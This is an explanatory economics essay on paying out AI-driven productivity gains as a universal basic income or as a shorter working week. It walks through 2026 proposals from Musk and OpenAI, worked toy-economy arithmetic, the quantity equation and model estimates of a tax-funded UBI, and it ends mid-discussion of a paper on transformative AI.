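# Paying out the gains from automation: basic income, purchasing power and the shorter working week

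## The proposal and the terms needed to judge it

When machines let an economy produce more with less human labour, the owners of the machines can keep the gain as profit, customers can receive it as lower prices, and workers can receive it as higher pay or shorter hours. Two policies aim to spread the gain widely. One is a universal basic income (UBI). The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), the charity that published Knight's *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (2026), defines this as a periodic cash payment to every person individually, with no means test (a check on what the person earns or owns) and no work requirement. The other is a shorter working week at unchanged weekly pay, which gives people the gain as free time.

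Both ideas predate artificial intelligence. In *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won't solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, Nicholson traces forms of basic income to Thomas More and Thomas Paine, and notes that more than three-quarters of Swiss voters rejected a national scheme in 2016. Earlier campaigners mostly wanted to reduce poverty or cut the cost of the welfare state. In 2026, several of the most prominent people in the debate over such payments run AI companies, and they present the payments as a response to job losses that their own products may cause.

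### The question in its 2026 form

On 17 April 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on X that a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid by cheque from the US federal government, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He added that there would be no inflation, because AI and robots would produce goods and services "far in excess of the increase in the money supply". Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses* reproduces the post in full. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes 'Universal High Income' to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* reports that when users asked how everyone could afford a penthouse, Musk replied that everyone could have one if they wanted, since output would be several orders of magnitude higher than today's.

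Musk has since repeated the claim without adding much. In June he wrote that the Treasury should send money directly to the people, and predicted that the United States could eventually face falling prices. Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*, noted that Musk gave no policy framework, funding mechanism or timeline. At the White House on 29 September, Musk again described universal high income as part of the most likely outcome, an "age of abundance" in which everyone would have better medical care than he has now. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, a reporter objected that this would not be true for people without a job. Musk answered that jobs have always changed.

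Eleven days before Musk's April post, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, issued a 13-page paper of policy ideas, which it introduced in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper covered payouts in both money and time. It proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and whose returns could go directly to citizens. It also proposed that governments encourage employers and unions to run 32-hour, four-day-week pilots "with no loss in pay that hold output and service levels constant", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. Employers would then turn the saved hours into a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or both.

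The proposed four-day week cuts working hours from 40 to 32 rather than fitting 40 hours into four days. Output is meant to stay the same, so staff would have to produce a quarter more per hour. Where AI does not make that possible, somebody has to pay for the missing work.

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists shorter hours under "efficiency dividends", which could also take the form of better benefits or higher pay. The company also wanted to shift taxation from labour towards capital. Angelo (2026), in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, quotes its suggestions of higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income or on sustained returns from AI, and perhaps taxes related to automated labour. OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and by 9 June it had received more than 400 responses to them.

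Musk and OpenAI propose different policies but rely on the same argument. Automation raises output per hour of work, and society can distribute that gain as income or as free time. Either way, purchasing power need not fall, because the economy can still produce at least as much as before. This means only that there would be enough goods for everyone to live as well as they do now. Musk also predicts in his post what prices will do, and arithmetic can show whether that prediction follows from the growth of output and money. The shared argument does not settle whether income or free time is better. Some people prefer shorter hours for reasons that have little to do with prices, such as the value of having a job.

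### Income, prices, productivity and slack

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "income", which can refer to a sum of money or to what the money buys. Nominal income is the sum of money, so a worker who earns $4,000 a month has a nominal income of $4,000 a month whatever happens to prices.

The price level is the average price of the things people buy. Statisticians usually track it by the cost of a fixed basket of goods and services. If a basket that cost $100 last year costs $110 now, the price level has risen by 10%. Inflation is a continuing rise in the price level, and deflation is a continuing fall. A single price can move against the average. For example, televisions may get cheaper in a year when rents climb.

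Real income, or purchasing power, is what a nominal income can buy:

real income = nominal income ÷ price level

Suppose the worker's pay rises from $4,000 to $4,400 while the price level rises from 1.00 to 1.10. Her real income is $4,400 ÷ 1.10, or $4,000 at last year's prices, so she can buy no more than before. If the price level instead fell to 0.80, an income of $3,200 would buy as much as $4,000 did. Falling prices are important to Musk's case because they would raise real incomes even if the cheques stayed the same size.

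Productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery that needs 40 hours of labour a week to make 2,000 loaves produces 50 loaves an hour. If a new oven lets the staff make the same 2,000 loaves in 32 hours, productivity rises to 62.5 loaves an hour. The bakery can then keep working 40 hours and sell 500 more loaves, cut the week to 32 hours and sell as many as before, or choose something in between. It cannot get both the full increase in output and the full cut in hours from the same improvement. Neither can a country, though proposals that promise both a generous basic income and a much shorter week sometimes imply that it can.

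Slack means idle workers and equipment. A restaurant with empty tables and idle cooks can serve more diners at the old prices, whereas a full restaurant has reason to charge more when more diners arrive. Slack and productivity gains both let output rise, but slack is existing capacity that goes unused for lack of customers, while a productivity gain adds new capacity, and there may or may not be customers for the extra output.

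A government can fund the payment by taxing some people and distributing the proceeds to everyone, which redistributes spending power, or by creating new money, which adds to total spending. Musk's sentence about the money supply suggests the second method, though he has not said so outright. The philosopher and basic-income advocate Karl Widerquist regards this as the weak point of the post. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he accepts that AI might increase output faster than the money supply grows, but calls it wishful thinking to rely on that year after year. He argues that a government would eventually have to restrain wealthier people's spending to keep prices in check, and that well-targeted taxes are the best way to do so.

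Widerquist also argues that a "high" income is the same kind of policy as a "basic" one. He uses "basic" to mean a base underneath whatever else a person earns. The lowest possible income is currently zero; a UBI raises that floor, and a high UBI raises it further. The size of the payment still matters a great deal to its cost and effects.

### Two meanings of "purchasing power unchanged"

Supporters and critics of basic income can both say that a payment would leave purchasing power unchanged, and mean nearly opposite things by it.

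If a machine takes over the job of the worker in the earlier example, a payment equal to her $4,000 monthly wage would let her buy everything she bought before without working, provided prices stay the same. A smaller payment would be enough if automation made goods cheaper. Supporters hope for this result, which matters to businesses as well as households because people without wages stop being customers. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) reports the futurist Martin Ford's argument that if jobs no longer provide consumers with purchasing power, something else must, or demand will fail even as the capacity to produce grows. Such an economy would have a great deal of slack, as defined above.

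Suppose instead that everyone keeps their job, the average income is $4,000 a month, and the government creates enough new money to send each person another $1,000 a month. Shops and factories are already at capacity, so they produce no more than before. Total spending rises by a quarter, and if prices do too, the average person's $5,000 buys what $4,000 used to buy. Purchasing power is again unchanged, but here that means the payment has failed to make people better off.

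In this example, the payment would buy nothing extra for the average household, but it would still change what other households can buy. A person with no other income would have $1,000, which would buy what $800 bought before. Someone on $8,000 would have $9,000, worth only $7,200 at the old prices. So even a payment that higher prices cancel completely on average would move purchasing power from richer people to poorer ones, through inflation instead of tax.

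Even under the hopeful meaning, a household's share of the economy's output can shrink. If output doubles and the household only keeps its old standard of living, its share halves. A displaced worker might reasonably accept this as protection against ruin and still object that others took all of the gain.

### Where Altman and Amodei stand

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was for years the technology industry's best-known supporter of basic income, and put $14 million into testing it. But on 30 April 2026 he told the chief executive of *The Atlantic* that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had. Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he said a fixed payment could be useful, but that the gains should be shared in a period when AI upsets the balance between labour and capital. According to Knight, he now favours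 ownership, through public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give people a share of AI computing capacity.

A fund that paid every citizen a regular cash dividend with no conditions would be paying a basic income by BIEN's definition. It would differ from a UBI funded by yearly taxation because the money would come from owning assets and the payment would rise and fall with the fund's returns.

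Altman's company, OpenAI, offered the US government 5% of its shares and wanted other large AI developers to do the same, the *Financial Times* reported in July, according to the Euronews account in Gooya News' *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026; the Persian title begins "A world without jobs?"). The plan is modelled on Alaska's practice of sharing oil revenue with its residents. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. That is the value of the asset, not an annual income from it. Senator Bernie Sanders, who discussed the plan with Altman, considers it far too little and wants a one-off 50% tax on the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

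Altman is closer to Musk on prices than on distribution. In March he spoke of a "forever deflationary world" in which measured GDP might plummet (Fortune, 2026). In August he rejected Musk's view that money will soon be irrelevant. He expects money still to matter in ten years and thinks AI is more likely to concentrate wealth than to spread it, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). Falling prices and concentrated wealth are compatible, since the price of goods does not determine who owns the companies that make them.

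In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, starts with better data on job losses and with incentives that keep people in work, such as wage insurance for those who have to take lower-paid jobs. He thinks long-term income support becomes necessary if displacement is large and permanently lowers the demand for labour. Taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could then finance a UBI, and he expects fast growth to create the tax base. Anthropic's policy framework follows the same order. It sets out responses to unemployment of about 5%, of 10% and at unprecedented levels, and includes basic income only in the last of these, beside sovereign wealth funds and equity sharing. Anthropic says it is less certain of the right answers for unprecedented levels of unemployment.

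### The two objections

Not all critics dispute the economics of abundance. *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*, published by Reason, accepted that AI will almost certainly push prices down but opposed the cheques, arguing that they would lead people to stop working. Two other objections concern what the money would buy.

The first is inflation. If payments raise spending faster than firms can raise output, prices rise and the payments lose some or all of their value. Nicholson expects this in housing, health and care, where land, planning rules and professional licensing limit supply however cheap software becomes.

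The second is capture, in which part of the payment ends up with sellers or asset owners. The main concern is assets whose supply cannot easily grow, such as well-located land. Economists call the income from owning them scarcity rent. Capture can happen without general inflation. If a landlord raises the rent by the full amount of the cheque, the tenant has gained nothing, even if supermarket prices stay the same.

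## The arithmetic of paying out a productivity gain as money or as time

In a hypothetical small economy, 100 people work 40 hours a week and each makes one unit of goods an hour, for a total of 4,000 units a week. Each unit sells for $25, so weekly sales are $100,000. The workers earn $20 an hour, or $800 a week each, which is $80,000 in total. The business owner keeps the other $20,000 as profit. Everyone spends what they receive, and for now the machines cost nothing to run.

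Then output per hour rises by 25%. If everyone still works 40 hours, they make 5,000 units a week. If they are content with the old 4,000 units, they need only 3,200 hours of work, or 32 hours each.

### Why a fifth fewer hours takes a quarter more output per hour

Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 32 removes 8 hours, or a fifth. The work done in those 8 hours now has to fit into the remaining 32. Since 8 is a quarter of 32, output per hour has to rise by 25% to make up for a 20% cut in hours.

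More generally, let *g* be the rise in productivity and *h* the cut in hours, both written as fractions. Output per worker changes by the factor (1 + g)(1 − h). It stays the same when that product equals 1, which gives:

g = h ÷ (1 − h), or equally h = g ÷ (1 + g)

Cutting the working week from 40 hours to 36, a 10% reduction, requires an 11.1% rise in productivity to keep output the same. A 30-hour week requires a 33.3% rise, and a 20-hour week requires output per hour to double. Each further hour off requires a larger rise in productivity than the one before, because fewer hours remain in which to make up the lost output. People can also take part of the gain as goods and part as free time. If productivity rises 25%, a 36-hour week yields 4,500 units, which is 12.5% more goods for 10% less work.

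If the working week falls from 40 hours to 32 and the weekly wage stays at $800, hourly pay rises 25%, from $20 to $25. Each hour also yields 25% more goods, so the labour in each unit still costs $20, and the owner can keep both the price and the profit unchanged.

Without the productivity gain, the same 32-hour week would yield only 3,200 units. At $25 each, they would bring in $80,000, all of which would go to wages. To get the $20,000 profit back, the owner would have to charge $31.25 a unit. A wage of $800 would then buy 25.6 units a week, down from 32, so the workers would have traded a fifth of their purchasing power for a fifth fewer working hours.

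### The same 800 hours, lost by twenty people

Suppose instead that the owner keeps the 40-hour week and dismisses 20 people. The remaining 80 each make 1.25 units an hour for 40 hours, which is again 4,000 units. This frees 800 hours of work a week, the same as the 32-hour week, but instead of 100 people each gaining 8 hours and keeping a full wage, 20 people each gain 40 hours and lose their wage.

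The lost wages have gone to the owner. The business still sells 4,000 units for $100,000, but it pays only $64,000 in wages, so profit rises from $20,000 to $36,000. Competition might have forced the owner to cut prices, which would have passed some of the $16,000 to customers, or the remaining staff might have bargained for a share. If the owner saved the money and nobody borrowed it to spend, some goods would go unsold and the economy would have slack.

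A government could tax the extra $16,000 and divide it equally among the 100 workers, giving each $160. (A true UBI would also include the owner, which changes the sums very little.) Total purchasing power then returns to where it started, because workers as a group have $80,000 to spend, the owner has $20,000, and there are still 4,000 units to buy. But the 80 workers who kept their jobs have $960 a week, 20% more than before, while the 20 who lost theirs have $160, a fifth of their old income. Sending the whole $16,000 to the dismissed workers would give each of them $800 again, but that would be an unemployment benefit, not a basic income.

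### Gross and net cost

A larger universal payment does more for people without jobs, and its net cost is far lower than its gross cost. Suppose everyone receives $400 a week. The gross cost is $40,000, or 40% of all spending in this economy. A 50% tax on wages takes $400 from each of the 80 people in work, which cancels their payment and raises $32,000. The owner pays the remaining $8,000, which goes to the 20 people without work. This is the net cost, because it is the only money that moves from one person to another.

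| Arrangement | Each person in work | Each dismissed person | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | $800 | none dismissed | $20,000 |
| 32-hour week at full pay | $800 | none dismissed | $20,000 |
| 20 dismissals, no payment | $800 | $0 | $36,000 |
| 20 dismissals, $160 to every worker | $960 | $160 | $20,000 |
| 20 dismissals, $400 to every worker | $800 | $400 | $28,000 |

Opponents of basic income usually quote its gross cost, while supporters quote its net cost. In *Debatable*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Bourne (2026) puts the cost of paying every American $1,000 a month at $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget. (For 340 million people it would be nearer $4.1 trillion.) In his reply to Musk, Widerquist cites a study he wrote with Jack Rossbach of Georgetown University in Qatar, which puts the net cost of a UBI just large enough to end official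 poverty at 2.67% of US GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago.

Widerquist and Rossbach assume a payment of $16,000 a year per adult and $8,000 per child, at a gross cost of $4.86 trillion. They tax all other income at 50% until a household's tax equals its payment. A single parent with one child receives $24,000. If she also earns $24,000, she pays $12,000 in tax and is $12,000 better off. She breaks even at earnings of $48,000. After subtracting what people pay back through this tax, the net cost is about $784 billion, roughly a sixth of the gross cost.

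The net figure is the better guide to purchasing power, because money that returns to the person who paid it gives nobody more to spend. But somebody still has to supply the $784 billion, and the estimate does not include a tax to raise it. The net figure also leaves out how the 50% rate that makes the net cost so low affects work. Anyone deciding whether to take an extra shift faces that rate on top of existing taxes. Estimating how strongly people respond to such rates requires economic models.

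The toy economy shows how severe that limit can be. If the government gave everyone $800 a week, enough to replace the lost wage in full, it would have to tax wages at 100% to leave people in work with no more than before. Nobody would then gain financially from having a job. If workers are to keep some of their wages, the owner has to end up with less than the original $20,000.

### Paying from taxes, dividends or new money

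A dividend can finance the same payment as the tax. If a public fund owned four-ninths of the business, it would receive $16,000 of the $36,000 profit and could pay every worker $160. The fund would first have to buy the shares or persuade the owner to hand them over.

Timing may matter as much as the arithmetic. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune (2026) that she worries the people who gain from AI will later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems, and that nobody yet knows who those people will be. If she is right, it may be easier to agree on a tax or a public stake now than after the gains arrive.

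Taxes and dividends only redistribute spending power, but they can raise total spending somewhat if the recipients spend more of each dollar than the owner would have. Fortune expected that effect to be modest among poorer recipients, many of whom have debts to pay off. New money adds to total spending directly, and whether prices rise depends on how much more there is to buy.

### Money, output and the price level

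Economists link the two with the quantity equation:

MV = PY

*M* is the stock of money. *V*, the velocity of money, is the number of times an average dollar buys newly made goods and services in a given period. *P* is the price level and *Y* is real output. The left side is total spending, and the right side is the total value of what people bought. In the example, if the money stock is $25,000 and an average dollar buys new goods four times a week, spending is $100,000 a week, which equals 4,000 units at $25 each.

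Steve Hanke, a professor of applied economics at Johns Hopkins University, told Fortune (2022) that the quantity theory "isn't really a theory" but an identity. Its equation is always true because economists calculate velocity by dividing total spending by the stock of money. Economists can use it to predict prices only if they also make an assumption about how velocity will change.

Assume that velocity stays at four and that the 100 workers use the 25% gain to make 5,000 units. The price then depends on how much money the government adds:

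| Increase in the money stock | Weekly spending | Price of a unit | Change in prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $20 | −20% |
| 10% | $110,000 | $22 | −12% |
| 25% | $125,000 | $25 | 0% |
| 40% | $140,000 | $28 | +12% |

The last row comes from dividing 1.40 by 1.25, which gives 1.12. For small changes, subtracting output growth from money growth is close enough.

Musk's claim passes this test as a conditional statement. If output grows "far in excess" of the money supply and velocity holds steady, there will be no inflation, and prices will fall. MacCulloch (2025) argued of an earlier version of the claim that prices stay flat when money grows in step with output, so they fall when money lags behind. Musk seems to accept this, since he regards "massive disinflation" as the greater worry, according to the Henry George School of Social Science's *What Would Henry George Say?*. Sridhar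 Vembu, the founder of the software company Zoho, saw a tension in the April post. Business Today's *AI impact* (2026) reported that Vembu thought Musk was assuming abundance would not lower prices. If abundance does lower prices, people need smaller cheques to live equally well.

Whether prices fall depends partly on the central bank's choices, which influence how fast money and spending grow. The US Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation and would normally try to raise spending if prices began to drop. The economist David Beckworth thinks that would be a mistake in an economy growing very fast. *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing*, by elsiejang1, describes his proposal that the Fed keep total money income growing at about 4% a year. If AI raised real output by 6% a year, prices would fall by about 2%, and everyone who spends money would get part of the gain without receiving a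 cheque.

### How large a cheque new money could fund

A basic income is paid regularly, which creates a difficulty the table does not show. In the example, a 25% increase in the money stock is $6,250, or $62.50 for each of the 100 workers. The government can hand this out once at stable prices. If it hands out another $6,250 the next week while output stays at 5,000 units, spending rises to $150,000 and the price to $30. This happens because the first week's money is still circulating when the second week's is added.

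A one-time rise in productivity can support a one-time issue of money, but a steady flow of new money needs output that keeps growing. The lasting part of the gain, an extra $25,000 of sales every week, goes to whoever receives the business's wages and profits. To share that out every week, the government needs a tax or a stake in the business.

A rough calculation for the United States starts with output of $29.3 trillion in 2024. If each dollar buys final output about 1.4 times a year, close to the recent American figure for a broad measure of money, the money stock is about $21 trillion. With output growing at 2.5% a year and prices stable, the government could issue roughly $520 billion of new money a year, or about $1,500 a person, assuming that banks, which create most new money when they lend, add none of their own. Paying everyone $1,000 a month in new money would take about $4.1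 trillion a year. The money stock would grow by almost 20% in the first year, and output would have to grow as fast to keep prices level. If the payment rose in line with national income, output would have to grow at that pace every year.

Growth like that would be far outside normal experience, but so is the economy Musk predicts. Widerquist therefore calls it wishful thinking to count on output growing faster than money year after year. His remedy, a tax on wealthier people, works in the toy economy because the owner spends less, which leaves goods for the people without jobs. Widerquist also doubts Musk's diagnosis. He points out that US unemployment is no higher than in the 1960s, after half a century of automation, and he blames automation more for low wages and insecurity than for joblessness. On that view, neither the case for a payment nor the need to fund it with taxes depends on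 mass unemployment.

### When velocity moves

The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* objects that Musk treats prices as a simple ratio of money to goods. The objection has some force, because velocity can change a great deal. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve expanded the money supply on a historic scale, but velocity fell and high inflation did not follow. The Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) attributed the absence of high inflation mainly to weak demand and to the years people needed to work through their debts.

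The pandemic went the other way. *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, notes that a broad measure of US money grew by 26% in the year to February 2021, and that inflation peaked at 9.1% in June 2022. The sixteen-month gap fits the delay of one to two years given in OMFIF's *US inflation surge is harbinger of what's to come* (2021), but prices did not rise by 26% in that time. Hanke maintains that the theory works in both episodes if one measures money properly. Even so, anyone planning a payment funded by newly created money would have to guess how quickly people will spend it. Broughel (2023) notes that to keep the value of money steady, its supply has to follow both output and the public's wish to hold cash, which he calls easier said than done. Workers who feared for their jobs might well save the money at first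 and spend it later.

*M* times *V* equals total spending, so measuring spending directly avoids the problem. Christensen (2026) does this for US consumers in *The Greenspan rule is still telling the Fed to hike*. In late November 2026 their spending was 6.2% higher than a year before, while he estimated that the underlying growth in the quantity they bought was a little over 2.5% a year. Spending should have been growing at about 4.5% to hit 2% inflation. At present, then, spending is growing faster than output, the reverse of what Musk's forecast requires, though these figures do not refute him because he is talking about the future.

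### Is AI cheap enough to bring prices down?

Although Hanke is a committed monetarist, his reply to Musk is about output rather than money. According to an August 2026 TechSpot report, he told Business Insider that businesses would not replace everybody with AI because it would cost them more than employing people. He also rejected the idea that the most advanced AI would become nearly free to use. Ordinary software usually costs little to supply to one more customer, whereas AI consumes power, water and equipment for as long as it runs.

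Suppose the AI system that raises productivity costs $6,000 a week to run. Dismissing 20 people still saves $16,000 in wages, but profit rises by only $10,000, which is the most a government can share out without cutting into the owner's old profit. If the system cost $16,000 a week, the owner would have no reason to dismiss anyone. Output per hour rises by 25% in each case, so productivity figures alone can overstate the gain available to distribute.

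Hanke makes a good case that abundance will not be free, but a weaker case that the gains will not be large. An AI system that costs half as much as the worker it replaces still leaves half the wage to share. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that costs will fall as hardware becomes more efficient. If they do, Hanke's objection will weaken further.

Economists at Deutsche Bank approached the matter in an unusual way, by asking AI systems. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Deutsche Bank asked AI if it's true…*, describes how Matthew Luzzetti's team asked three of them to put probabilities on four outcomes, from AI raising US inflation to AI reducing it meaningfully. All three thought it most likely that AI would make little difference within a year. They also thought a rise more likely than a meaningful fall:

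| System | AI raises inflation within a year | AI meaningfully lowers it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| dbLumina (Deutsche Bank) | 40% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 25% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 20% | 5% |

Over five years the answers moved towards lower inflation, though a dramatic fall in prices remained unlikely. These numbers deserve little weight as forecasts, because the systems learned from what economists have written. Luzzetti's team suggested that the systems might simply be hedging as economists do. The reasoning in the answers is more useful. Companies are spending heavily on data centres, chips and electricity now, and any extra output will come later. In the quantity equation, spending rises before *Y* does. Cheques sent during the building phase would add to demand while AI was already pushing some prices up.

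### When money and time are worth the same

Each week, the productivity gain can give the 100 workers as a group either 1,000 more units of goods or 800 more hours of free time. A society can choose freely between the two only if the gain is spread across jobs, nobody has already claimed it, and supply can adjust to demand.

To see why the spread matters, suppose 60 of the 100 people work in a factory and 40 look after the sick. Factory productivity rises by 50%, so the factory's old output now needs 1,600 hours a week. Care still needs 1,600, so the total is again 3,200 hours, or 32 each. At 32 hours a week, care needs 50 people, so ten factory workers would have to become carers for everyone to get the shorter week. If nobody moves, the factory staff can work 26 hours and 40 minutes a week while the carers still work 40 hours. The gain is easier to share as money than as time, since a government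 can tax the factory's gain and pay part of it to the carers.

The gain also has to be available. If the owner has already kept it as profit, it has to be recovered through bargaining or law to fund a shorter week at full pay, or through tax to fund a basic income. Sometimes the gain has gone to customers instead. Reason gives the example of translation, where AI lowered prices and people bought more of the service. Customers received much of that gain, so translation firms had less left to fund shorter hours for their translators.

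Tax may be harder to collect than the toy economy suggests. Jean (2026), chief economist of the Canadian financial group Desjardins, argues in *Universal Basic Income* that AI's gains can pay for a UBI only if four conditions hold at once. The gains must be large and lasting. Governments must be able to tax them, although a company that replaces its staff with AI can book its profits in a low-tax country. Countries must stop undercutting one another's taxes, and the existing 15% global minimum for multinationals is well below what a UBI would need. And compensating the workers whom AI displaces must not use up the whole gain. The example with 20 dismissals fails this last condition, because output is still 4,000 units and the $16,000 only just replaces the lost wages, leaving nothing to make anyone else richer.

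A shorter week avoids some of these problems because employers give workers the gain directly as time off, so the government doesn't have to identify and tax it. But it does nothing for people without jobs, such as carers at home or those too ill to work, whereas a UBI reaches them.

Supply matters because people do not spend all their extra money on things that have become cheaper to make. If they spend their payments on factory goods, the factory can make more. But if they want more care and nobody moves into caring work, the price of care rises, as does the price of anything else in fixed supply, such as well-located land. Free time runs into this limit less often, though 100 people with Fridays off may all want to use the same tennis court.

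Even when all these conditions hold, the same gain can't be paid out in full as both time and money. Suppose the owner agrees to a 32-hour week at full pay, and the government then taxes the business $16,000 a week to fund a basic income, on the grounds that productivity has risen by 25%. The shorter week has already used up that rise, so profit is still $20,000 and the tax leaves the owner with $4,000. To have both 25% more goods and a 32-hour week, the workers would need to produce 56.25% more an hour.

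## What economic models predict for a tax-funded basic income

In the toy economy, a 50% tax on wages helped to fund $400 a week for everyone, and the people with jobs kept working 40 hours. Real workers might work less, because the payment makes it easier to live on fewer hours of work and the tax takes half of what an extra hour earns. If they did, the economy would produce less, and the government would have to raise the tax rate to keep the payment going.

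Economists trace these effects with general-equilibrium models. A typical model simulates many households that choose how much to work, spend and save at given wages, interest rates and taxes. Their choices determine how much labour and capital firms can use, which in turn determines output, wages and interest rates. The model then adjusts the tax rate to balance the government's budget and recalculates the households' choices, repeating these steps until the results stop changing.

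### $1,000 a month from a tax on wages

Daruich and Fernández (2024), in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*, built such a model of the US economy. Every adult receives $8,000 a year in 2000 prices, or about $1,000 a month in 2020 prices. The payment comes on top of existing benefits, and a higher tax on wages funds it. The simulated people choose whether to go to college, how much to work and save, and how much to spend on developing their children's skills and pass on to them as money. The model assumes no boost to productivity, so it tests a basic income without gains from automation to share out.

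In the long run, output falls by 19.5%, the capital stock by 25.8% and hours worked by 21.3%, according to the published version's appendix. Wages fall by about 4%, because each worker has less capital to work with. The tax on an extra dollar of wages rises from about a third to about two-thirds. Part of that increase comes from the shrinking economy, because payments that cost 18% of output at the start cost more than 22% once output has fallen by a fifth.

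Hours worked fall by about a fifth, equivalent to cutting a 40-hour week to 32. Output per hour barely changes, so people give up goods for most of the extra free time, as the workers in the toy economy did when they shortened their week without a productivity gain.

Daruich and Fernández measure the welfare loss as the share of their consumption people would give up to avoid the policy. The measure counts free time as well as spending, so it already includes the benefit of working less. People who are adults when the payments begin lose the equivalent of 5.9% of their consumption on average, while those born after the economy has fully adjusted lose 21.9%.

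The effects vary widely around these averages. In the August 2022 version, whose main results are very close to the published ones, the least-skilled quarter of adults gain 1.7%, while the most-skilled quarter lose 13.2%. College-educated adults lose 11.9%, while the rest lose 3.1%. Inequality in after-tax income, measured by the variance of its logarithm, falls by half. Even so, only about a quarter of adults would favour the policy.

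Daruich and Fernández add the effects one at a time to find out where the losses come from. If a single generation receives the payments for life and nobody funds them, its members gain 27.3%, work 9.6% fewer hours and invest more in their children. If that generation pays the tax itself, it loses 4% and works 17.1% fewer hours, and more than half of that drop in hours occurs even without the tax. Extending the policy to everyone raises the loss to 7.4% for current adults and 28.6% for later generations. Letting wages and interest rates adjust reduces these losses to 6% and 22.3%, partly because a higher interest rate encourages saving.

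Participants in a randomised trial of cash payments receive money that somebody else provides, so the trial resembles the case in which nobody has to fund the payments. Good results in a trial and bad results in a model of a tax-funded basic income can therefore both be right.

### How much depends on the tax and the response

Changing the assumptions or the tax can shrink the losses a great deal, or turn them into gains:

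| Version of the model | Welfare of current adults | Welfare of people born in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, funded by a wage tax | −5.9% | −21.9% |
| Wages vary more (variance of shocks doubled) | −3.5% | −18.3% |
| Payment replaces an existing flat transfer | −3.0% | −12.3% |
| Hours respond less to pay | −2.1% | −11.7% |
| Capital stock and interest rate stay fixed | +2.4% | −4.2% |
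| Funded by a consumption tax instead | +1.6% | +7.2% |

(The results for less responsive hours and fixed capital come from the 2022 version.)

In the main version of their model, Daruich and Fernández assume that a temporary 10% rise in take-home hourly pay would lead people to work about 5% more. Lowering that response to about 3.3% roughly halves the long-run loss. To check their assumptions, they gave some simulated people lottery prizes. These simulated winners cut their annual earnings by $2.20 for every $100 they won, close to the $2.34 that economists have found among American winners but well above the $1.31 found in Sweden.

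In the model, an extra $1,000 a year raises test scores by 1.1% to 2.8% of a standard deviation among children in families earning up to $30,000, while the study used for comparison found about 4.1%, with a wide margin of error. The model's effect is larger among families out of work, at 8.1%. If extra money helps the children of low-paid workers more than the model assumes, the model overstates the long-run loss. The link between parents' spending and children's skills matters considerably, because without it that loss falls to 12.6%.

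If the capital stock is held fixed, savings from abroad in effect make up the difference when the country's own people save less. Wages then rise instead of falling, and revenue from taxes on capital holds up. The result for an open economy could therefore be much better than the main result, although the United States is probably too large to borrow from abroad without affecting interest rates.

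A tax on consumption reverses the result for both groups, even though output still falls by 7.1%. The rate has to rise from 5% to about 43%, which raises shop prices so much that the $8,000 payment buys what about $5,900 bought before. Higher prices therefore absorb about a quarter of the payment, but that money goes to the government to fund the payments, whereas in capture it would go to sellers. Daruich and Fernández attribute the welfare gain to the change of tax and not to the basic income. In their model, a country would benefit from taxing consumption more and wages less even if it paid no basic income.

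Luduvice, in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Universal Basic Income Programs*, also uses a consumption tax. When a basic income replaces the existing US income-support system at the same total cost, output and employment rise and inequality falls. A payment of $1,000 a month requires a much higher tax, and output and employment fall. Daruich and Fernández report that an earlier version of Luduvice's study nonetheless found long-run welfare gains from a payment of about that size. Conesa, Li and Li found the same with a progressive consumption tax. Neither model includes parents' spending on their children's skills, so a basic income cannot cause the long-run damage that it causes in Daruich and Fernández's model.

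Economic models consistently show that a generous basic income funded by taxing wages is costly, but their results differ on consumption taxes and on whether a basic income should replace existing benefits. Gustavo Ventura, an economist at Arizona State University, went further than this evidence allows when he told Daniela Blei of the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that recent work shows UBI to be "generically a bad idea" in macroeconomic settings. His own model, written with Guner and Kaygusuz, showed no gain from a basic income but a very small gain, 0.06%, from replacing means-tested benefits with a negative income tax, which combines a flat payment to everyone with a proportional tax.

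### What to tax when machines do most of the work

If AI took over most jobs, a tax on wages would raise very little. Suppose a basic income costs 18% of national output. A flat 30% tax on wages covers that cost when wages make up 60% of output, but if their share fell to 18%, the tax would have to take all of them.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the alternatives. The paper defines transformative AI as AI that allows machines to do every economically valuable task better than people. In its framework, production needs physical capital, such as machines, computer chips and robots, and instructions that direct the capital. People and AI software both supply instructions.

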